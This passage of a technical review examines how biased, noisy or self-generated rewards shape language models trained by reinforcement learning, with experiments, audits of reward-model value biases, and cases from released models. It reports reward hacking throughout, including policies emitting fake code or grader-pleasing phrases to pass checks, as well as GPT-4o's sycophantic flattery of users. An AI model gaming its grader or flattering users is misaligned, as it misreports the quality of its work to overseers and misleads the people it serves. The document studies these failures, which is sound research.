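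Pass rates may explain these results. Fake code almost never gives the right answer, so it passes about as often as the keyword triggers a pass. The models solved about 20% of sums at the start and about 90% after training with an accurate grader. If fake code always passes, it earns more reward than honest arithmetic throughout training. If it passes 80% of the time, arithmetic earns more once the model gets more than 80% of its sums right. If it passes 50% of the time, the model reaches that point much sooner. Beginning an answer with "Certainly" doesn't reduce accuracy, so there is no point at which honest arithmetic earns more without it. Making the reward for "Certainly" less reliable improved final accuracy only gradually.

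Random and consistent errors are hard to compare at equal rates because the policy changes how often consistent errors occur. For example, a grader that accepted answers close to the correct value was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training, without matching error rates.

| Errors in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
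| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| passes any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| passes any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did damage too, especially to OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the grader randomly marked half of its correct answers wrong. But every grader that passed wrong answers for a consistent reason did more damage than one that passed half of them at random.

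Egashira and colleagues also trained OLMo in about 60 runs, each with a grader that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show how the phrase's starting frequency and its link with correct answers interact. The third column gives the average advantage that an accurate grader would assign to answers with the phrase.

| Phrase | Frequency at the start | True advantage | Correct after training |
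|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases were about equally bad signs, but one disappeared from the policy's answers and the other ended up in all of them. Both guaranteed a pass, so at first they earned much more reward than doing the arithmetic. That advantage shrank as the policy learned to add, and the phrase that disappeared, which was rarer, probably hadn't spread far enough before then.

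Errors tied to single prompts should largely cancel. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a test of this in which incomplete unit tests passed some wrong programs. This raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. In another study, the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

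Even for random errors, how the errors are grouped can matter more than how often they occur. In a third study from the survey, reversing every score in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of normal training, while reversing 10% of individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because in many groups all the answers get the same score. If all eight answers pass and the error reverses all eight scores, the scores are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If the error reverses only one score, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6.

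### Longer exposure to a biased reward

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied how long a faulty reward lasts. They used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, to train simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, to move forward. Every agent first trained for a million time steps on the true reward, then for another 0.25 to 1.0 million on a reward with an error. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

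The static bias condition subtracted 1 from every reward that Hopper received. Its true return, the total it would have earned under the correct reward, fell by 36% after 0.25 million steps, 38% after 0.5 million, 30% after 0.75 million and 42% after 1.0 million. These differences show no clear trend and are small compared with the variation between seeds. Most of the loss appeared within the first 0.25 million steps, and it largely stopped growing after that.

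This experiment subtracted 1 from every reward, so it did not test a preference. If all episodes had the same length, the subtraction would lower every total equally and give the agent no reason to change its behaviour, and GRPO would cancel the shift completely. But a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and the standard reward includes 1 point for each time step it stays up. The subtraction cancels that point. The robot still earns points for moving forward, so it has reason to stay up, but it now loses less reward by falling, which makes a faster, riskier gait more attractive.

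In the other condition, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of each advantage with a fixed probability. They call this dynamic bias, but the probability determines whether it acts as noise or as a bias. Reversing 30% of the signs shrinks the average update to 40% of its normal size without changing its direction. At 50%, the average update is zero and only noise remains. At 70%, the average update is again 40% of its normal size, but in the opposite direction. These figures are approximate because of PPO's clipping. The table gives the change in true return.

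| Agent | Signs reversed | 0.25 million steps | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | −9% | +1% | −21% |
| Hopper | 50% | −53% | −56% | −84% |
| Hopper | 70% | −89% | −95% | −98% |
| Walker | 30% | +6% | +9% | +15% |
| Walker | 50% | −10% | −30% | −44% |
| Walker | 70% | −50% | −86% | −98% |

At 30%, Walker kept improving even though nearly a third of its updates pointed the wrong way, as the one-feature model would predict for noise. At 70%, the error had a consistent direction, and the damage grew with exposure until almost no skill remained. Noise can also do serious harm, since random updates alone destroyed most of Hopper's skill at 50%. A good gait probably requires many weights to work together, so random changes are more likely to break it than improve it. Zhang and colleagues compared each agent with its own earlier performance, not with agents that continued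 on the true reward, so the smaller changes may be ordinary fluctuation.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions. For questions about percentages, ratios and fractions, they multiplied the final answer by 1.25. Accuracy on those questions fell from 67% to 11% within 1,000 steps and to 6% by step 3,000, then stayed there until step 8,000. The model was learning from demonstrations, though, so this speed is weak evidence about how quickly a model would change when trained on scores.

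### Rewards from the policy's own answers

The graders described so far had biases that the experimenters chose in advance. A policy can also grade itself when there is no answer key. It samples several answers to a question and receives a reward for each one that matches the most common answer, so its own errors help set the reward.

A small change to the one-feature model shows what this does. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, the policy gives the first with probability p, and each answer earns a reward equal to its share of the samples. In a large group the first answer then earns 2p − 1 more than the second, so the expected change in its logit is

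α · p(1 − p) · (2p − 1)

The more common answer has a bonus of 0.2 at p = 0.6 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. The answer that starts out more common tends to become even more common, whether or not it is correct.

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic and injected controlled errors into otherwise correct rewards. More error slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. With the amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. This is one of the few comparisons at equal error rates, but it compares two directions of error rather than noise with bias. They also varied how closely the rewards depended on the policy's own current answers. Closer dependence helped when the policy's most common answer was correct and hurt when it was wrong.

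In real self-rewarding runs, Tan, Yuan and colleagues saw errors accumulate during training and shift toward rewarding wrong answers. Having several policies vote reduced the problem, and the resulting model performed within 3.6% of one trained with an answer key.

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another result, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority answers were. When the majority is wrong and the other answers are scattered, most wrong answers don't match it and so correctly earn no reward. This stops being true as the policy settles on one wrong answer. On large training sets, every self-generated reward in one study eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

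In these runs, the policy exaggerates what it already tended to say rather than learning an outside grader's values. But a developer who repeatedly replaces the judge with the latest version of the policy could create a similar loop for tone or opinion.

### Learning rates and KL penalties

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overoptimization, in which a policy's score from the reward model it trains against keeps rising, while its quality by a better measure rises and then falls. The paper plots this fall against how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which depends on both the learning rate and the length of the run.

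Later work has tracked the same gap over training steps with language models as judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A difference in leniency alone shifts one judge's curve by a constant amount, so a widening gap suggests another problem, such as a preference for a feature that is spreading through the answers. Gupta and Joshi report one such measurement on medical questions. Of the rubric criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

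A search of recent work found no experiment that deliberately introduces a consistent bias and then varies only the learning rate. The closest is Çağatan and Akgün's *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries scored by a reward model, and measured how often another language model preferred the models' summaries to reference summaries. Most of their runs replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over more outputs.

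At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three model sizes quickly overoptimized, whatever the weight of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably, and the smallest improved even without the bonus. The middle model still overoptimized at 10⁻⁷, and even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty instead of the bonus, training was stable at 10⁻⁶.

The learning rate clearly mattered, but a run with a lower rate also moves less far from the starting policy before it ends. The one-feature model predicts that a lower rate delays drift without preventing it, and these runs can't rule that out. In the smallest and largest models, the distance from the starting policy grew at a roughly steady rate, and nothing pulled it back. The reward model's biases were also unknown, and each condition had only one seed, so the odd result for the middle model could be chance. The results do support the earlier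 conclusion about clipping, because the middle model overoptimized even when Çağatan and Akgün made the clipping range extremely narrow.

Other researchers have varied the learning rate without measuring bias. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared rates above and below a common default and found lasting differences in validation reward. A biased grader inflates that reward, so the comparison can't show which rate leads to less value transfer.

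Evidence on the KL penalty is a little better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used the same learning rate for four models but penalty weights from 0.005 to 0.1. If the models' rewards were on the same scale, the earlier limit of b / B implies that a bias of 0.02 could raise confident wording from 50% to 55% of outputs at the highest weight and to 98% at the lowest.

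Some recipes also change the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty in stages. One resets the reference to the current policy at each stage, and the other keeps the original reference and divides the penalty's weight by 2, then 3, and so on. If every stage runs to completion, both allow the same final policy, so a consistent bias could shift it by a further b / B at each stage. In practice, resetting gave better results, as did longer intervals between resets. The damage from a biased reward therefore depends on how the penalty is loosened as well as on how far the policy is allowed to move. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a related theoretical analysis, treats a weaker penalty as stronger pressure on the policy to score well with the grader,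 and examines how this affects the policy's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs.

A penalty strong enough to limit the effect of a grader's small biases may also prevent its random errors from averaging out. Random errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J, the difference in their pass rates, so the penalty stops learning after J / B logits instead of 1 / B. Suppose a policy gets 20% of answers right and the penalty's weight, B, is 0.2. Training with a perfect grader could raise accuracy to 97%, while a grader with J = 0.3 could raise it only to about 53%, however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a KL penalty and no clipping in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

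### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards can change a policy considerably, even though they carry no information about the task or about anyone's values. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or became worse, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on a newer set of competition problems.

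Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which can stop positive and negative random advantages from cancelling on average as they otherwise would. Suppose clipping stops updates from pushing a token's probability more than 20% above or below its starting value. A token that starts at 2% can reach the upper limit of 2.4%, after which positive advantages have no effect but negative ones still push it down. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, but it can fall to its lower limit of 72%, where negative advantages have no effect and positive ones still push it up. Random rewards therefore tend to favour whatever the policy is already likely to produce. Shao and colleagues argued that in Qwen's case this was reasoning in code, which happened to suit mathematics.

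*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, those tokens may have come from memorized answers. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Random rewards could have helped it retrieve the answers. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations, which Qwen couldn't have memorized.

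*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping explains the gains. Gupta and Joshi report that it found the effect of clipping too small to provide a learning signal, found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed them to how strong the model already was. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained on mathematics prompts, but when trained on ordinary chat prompts it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

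Under either explanation, the policy changed a lot even though the mutual information between its weights and any grader's values was zero. The policy's own tendencies and the training algorithm determined the direction of the change. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend a run with random rewards as a standard control.

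## Audits of how consistent reward models' biases are

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted the grader's bias themselves and knew that it always favored the same kind of answer. A developer who uses an existing reward model doesn't know whether its biases are consistent, but can audit it before training by checking whether it keeps scoring the same kind of answer higher. Recent audits have found preferences that hold across many wordings of a question, and errors that graders from different companies share.

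### Scoring one-word answers

Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model to score responses. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's values survive this training. Their method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-rated one-token answers.

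An earlier search of this kind compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list separates words about agency, or pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), from words about communion, or forming and keeping relationships ("love", "friends"). They ranked 263 of these words by the scores that ten leading open reward models gave them. Four of the models were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They asked the question in 54 wordings, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

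The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were responding to what the words meant as answers, not just favouring certain words. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

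A second list covers five moral concerns. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On questions about the worst thing, only the difference in care clearly reversed. For each of authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, which is weaker evidence of a value.

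Model size could explain part of the gap, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. Comparisons of the base models themselves make that explanation less likely.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the rankings again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions they came from showed this pattern, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

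They also compared the two models by running the formula for KL-penalised training backwards. If training with a penalty weight B turned policy π₁ into policy π₂, the reward must have been, up to a constant,

r(y) = B · log(π₂(y) / π₁(y))

One can therefore treat Llama as if it were a trained version of Gemma and calculate the reward that would have produced it. The plain log-ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the token's average probability:

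score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with any of ten words about authority, and the score recovered all ten.

Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, above only a formatting mark. In all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" scored above "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

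A KL penalty doesn't protect against this source of bias. It keeps the policy near its starting point, but the bias enters through the reward. If the policy and the reward model share a base model, the policy probably starts with the same bias, and the reward may strengthen it.

### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical settings and data for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons. They also drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

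On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. Across the finished models, the source of the data made little difference to the gap. More data reduced it, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and its difference from the Llama one persisted even after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. However, that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. The figure of 100,000 is a rough guide because the controlled experiments used only one reward model for each combination of base model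 and dataset.

### Biases that come from raters

Preference data can also add a bias of its own. Reward models commonly learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response y to response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of the preference. If something shifts the raters' log-odds, a reward model that fits the data exactly will shift its reward difference by the same amount.

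If raters should be indifferent between a confident and a hedged answer but choose the confident one 55% of the time, the fitted reward for confidence is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. At a KL penalty weight of 0.04, that would allow a shift of up to 5 logits in the policy. The same five-point change raises the reward difference more near the extremes, where moving a preference from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

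*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies this arithmetic to raters under stress. The paper's example is that stressed raters may favor responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and without conditions. If a fraction f of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress raises their probability of choosing such a response by δ, the overall probability of choosing it rises by f · δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted reward.

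Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of this shifted preference more precise but doesn't remove the shift. Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, so a large workforce provides less evidence than the same number of independent raters would. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce wouldn't expose the shift either, because those labels contain it too.

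These values are illustrative. The paper proposes a framework and an audit, but nobody has yet shown that strain changes preference labels in this way. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The Bradley-Terry arithmetic applies to any consistent shift, including one introduced by a language model that supplies the labels.

### Rewording and repeated scoring

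In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how much of a judge's error is noise from sampling its verdicts. They sampled several verdicts from the same judge on LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead judges, and calculated how strongly the errors correlated between samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that a judge always repeats its mistakes, and a correlation of 0 would mean that each mistake is independent.

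The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Majority voting over repeated samples therefore helped very little. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Errors that recur on single items don't necessarily share a direction, but Yang and colleagues also tested two biases that do. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7. A consistent preference for the first position becomes noise if the developer randomises the order, because it depends on where a response appears rather than what it contains. Randomising the order doesn't help against a preference for longer answers, because padding is part of the response. The measured bias under harmless padding was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

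The 54 wordings used by Christian and colleagues provide the best evidence that a reward model's preference holds when the prompt is reworded, but all are questions about what the best or worst thing is. How far a policy drifts depends on the average bias over its training prompts, which might include cooking, tax law and poetry. A reward model that prefers "Freedom" as a one-word answer may show no similar preference on many of those prompts.

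### Errors that graders share

If graders made unrelated errors, a developer could cancel most of them by combining several graders. For n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent graders is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

This can't exceed 1/ρ, however many graders the developer adds. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ for several panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public benchmark.

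| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five open models, two prompt formats each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three strongest judges came from three different companies and made few errors, but their errors were largely the same. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent. Errors correlated much less between frontier and open models, at 0.07, so mixing them added independent evidence. Adding the five open judges to the six frontier judges raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%.

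Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Adding the second judge was equivalent to adding 0.11 of an independent judge. Judges from the same model family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but slightly fewer on RewardBench. Changing the prompt format made no difference on RewardBench.

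Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and this figure stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across other datasets, prompt wordings and temperatures. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

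Correlated errors alone don't establish a shared preference, because the same items may be hard for all the graders. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the gap on the main dataset. Some of the errors also had a clear direction. Where all nine judges were wrong, 51% of the errors were false labels of contradiction, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions.

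In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)*, two different kinds of automatic judge both tended to mark work lower than human raters did. This shared error matters less for training, because GRPO cancels severity that applies equally to every answer in a group. Errors that the judge shares with the policy are more harmful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* describes how a judge that makes the same mistake as the model under test will mark the wrong answer as correct. In training, such a judge would reward the policy for their shared mistakes.

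### Averaging and rotating graders

Suppose grader k has a bias of c + dₖ toward confident wording, where c is the part that all the graders share and dₖ is its own. The average of K graders has a bias of

c + (d₁ + … + d_K) / K

If the shared bias c is 0.02 and the graders' individual biases typically differ from zero by 0.04, averaging a panel of four typically leaves about 0.02 of individual bias, and averaging a panel of a hundred leaves about 0.004. The shared bias stays at 0.02. If the panel doesn't change during the run, the remaining individual bias also accumulates.

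Rotating the graders, so that a different one scores each update, causes the same average drift as averaging their scores, because the graders' effects on the policy add up over time, but it makes the policy's path noisier. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may make averaging worse than using one grader. When the answers in a group are equally good, averaging four graders halves the independent noise in their scores but leaves their shared bias intact, so the bias counts for up to twice as much after the division.

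The most direct test of shared origins, though now rather old, is *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. They compared panels of five reward models from one pretraining run with panels of five from different runs. In one test, the reward models picked the best of many sampled summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with summaries from the untrained policy. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a panel from one pretraining run and 90% with a panel from different runs.

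The more varied panels also gave better results in reinforcement learning, but they didn't remove preferences that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the proportion of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the preferred answers in the preference data and about 8% of the rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length under a panel trained to judge their quality. All the reward models were trained on the same preference data, and their base models differed only in random seed and in which part of one text collection was used to train them, so they could easily have acquired the same bias.

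Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaged scores from graders that had less in common. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics and rewarded each solution by the probability that a grader would answer "Yes" when asked if it was correct. When the policy graded itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a much longer run it then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

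Averaging the policy's own grade with those of a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model made the reward rise more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found phrases that most of the graders accepted. Including the true answer in the grading prompt for just 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse.

Neither experiment rotated the graders or measured values such as agency and communion, so it remains a prediction that a panel of Llama-based reward models would keep Llama's preference for agency. Mixing in Gemma-based models should weaken that preference, but comparing the two families cannot reveal biases they share. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers. If that reflects a bias common to both families, a mixed panel would preserve it.

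### From a score difference to a trained policy

Christian and colleagues suggest that the differences they found will show up in language models trained on these rewards, but they didn't train any policies. They report differences in rank, whereas how strongly a response affects the policy during training depends on how far its score is from the others in its group. Most of their results also concern single words. They cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which is still far shorter than a normal response.

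A policy may also fail to learn a bias that an audit has correctly identified. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the policy never learned the behavior that two of the eight planted bonuses rewarded, although the judge gave those bonuses throughout training. Kim and Choi's judges had measurable preferences for animals, but policies from another model family did not acquire those preferences.

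An audit done before training may also fail to predict what a grader will favour later. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less and less about a policy's summaries as reinforcement learning changed them, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

Developers have to examine a policy to find out whether it has absorbed a preference, and general benchmarks may not be sensitive enough. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, some of the policies that learned to exploit a bonus lost very little on such benchmarks. A better test would be to count how often the preferred feature appears in the policy's answers before and after training, and to do the same for a policy trained with a different grader.

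## Grader quirks that reached released models

Several companies have traced an unwanted habit in one of their own models to a reward. These models are larger than the ones in the experiments so far, their training runs are longer, and developers sometimes use one model's outputs to train the next. But the evidence about causes is usually weaker because it doesn't come from pairs of runs that differ only in the reward.

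### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

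The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

The instructions explain part of this difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement-learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high" but doesn't say how much higher they were.

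The 76.2% measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how large it was. If the bias had been equally strong in every dataset but reversed in the other 23.8%, averaging over prompts would have left about half of it.

OpenAI compared answers to the same task but did not control for other differences between them. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness. Replacing each creature word with a plain one and scoring the answer again would show how much the creature word itself affected the score.

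OpenAI also tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only with the instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Raising the logit of a rare word by a fixed amount multiplies its frequency by the same factor, however rare it was at first. We would therefore expect equal proportional increases if training strengthened a tendency that all prompts share.

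A rise of 175% corresponds to about 1 logit. With *DeepSeekMath*'s KL penalty weight of 0.04, a bias of 0.04 would be enough to cause that rise, but OpenAI gives neither its penalty weight nor the scale of its rewards.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Retiring the personality removed its playful instructions but left the trained weights unchanged, so the drop doesn't show the effect of the reward. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data with creature words. It reports no comparison run without the reward, and says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the personality training.

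### From one version to the next

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. The supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further searches also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

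During a reinforcement-learning run, a habit grows because the grader keeps rewarding it. The habit can pass to the next model without any further reward if developers use the first model's outputs as demonstrations.

A calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of answers before any reward, and reinforcement learning multiplies its frequency by 2.75 (a 175% rise) in each version. In the first column of results, the word always has its original frequency in the fine-tuning data that each version starts from. In the other two columns, half of each new version's fine-tuning data consists of the previous version's answers.

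| Version | Reward kept, no reuse | Reward kept, half reused | Reward removed after version 1, half reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.52% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.28% | 0.85% | 0.14% |

The habit grows from version to version if the reward stays in place and developers reuse each model's answers as demonstrations for the next. Without reuse, it returns to the same level each time. If the reward is removed but reuse continues, the habit persists for a while, but the other data halve the excess with each new version. This assumes that developers reuse a random sample of answers. If they pick the highest-scoring answers, the grader's preference also affects which demonstrations they choose.

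Reusing randomly chosen answers adds no information about the grader beyond the earlier scores, but it can still change the next policy a lot.

OpenAI doesn't report how much the reused answers contributed to GPT-5.5's habit, and the model's training may also have included the reward. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures. This reduces how many mentions users see but doesn't change the model's weights.

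### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update within days because of a different habit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

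The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of two signals can reverse a bias even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.02 off the score of a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.06. With weights of 80% and 20%, the total bias is −0.004, and the policy slowly becomes less flattering. If the weights change to 70% and 30%, the bias becomes +0.004 and the policy drifts toward flattery. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published no measurements of how strongly its signals favoured or penalised flattery.

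Research on other models suggests that people tend to reward agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings. It also describes three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they still rated the validating assistants higher.

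OpenAI's account gives no measurements from training, so it doesn't show whether the flattery built up gradually. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so this one probably had the same bias as the reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

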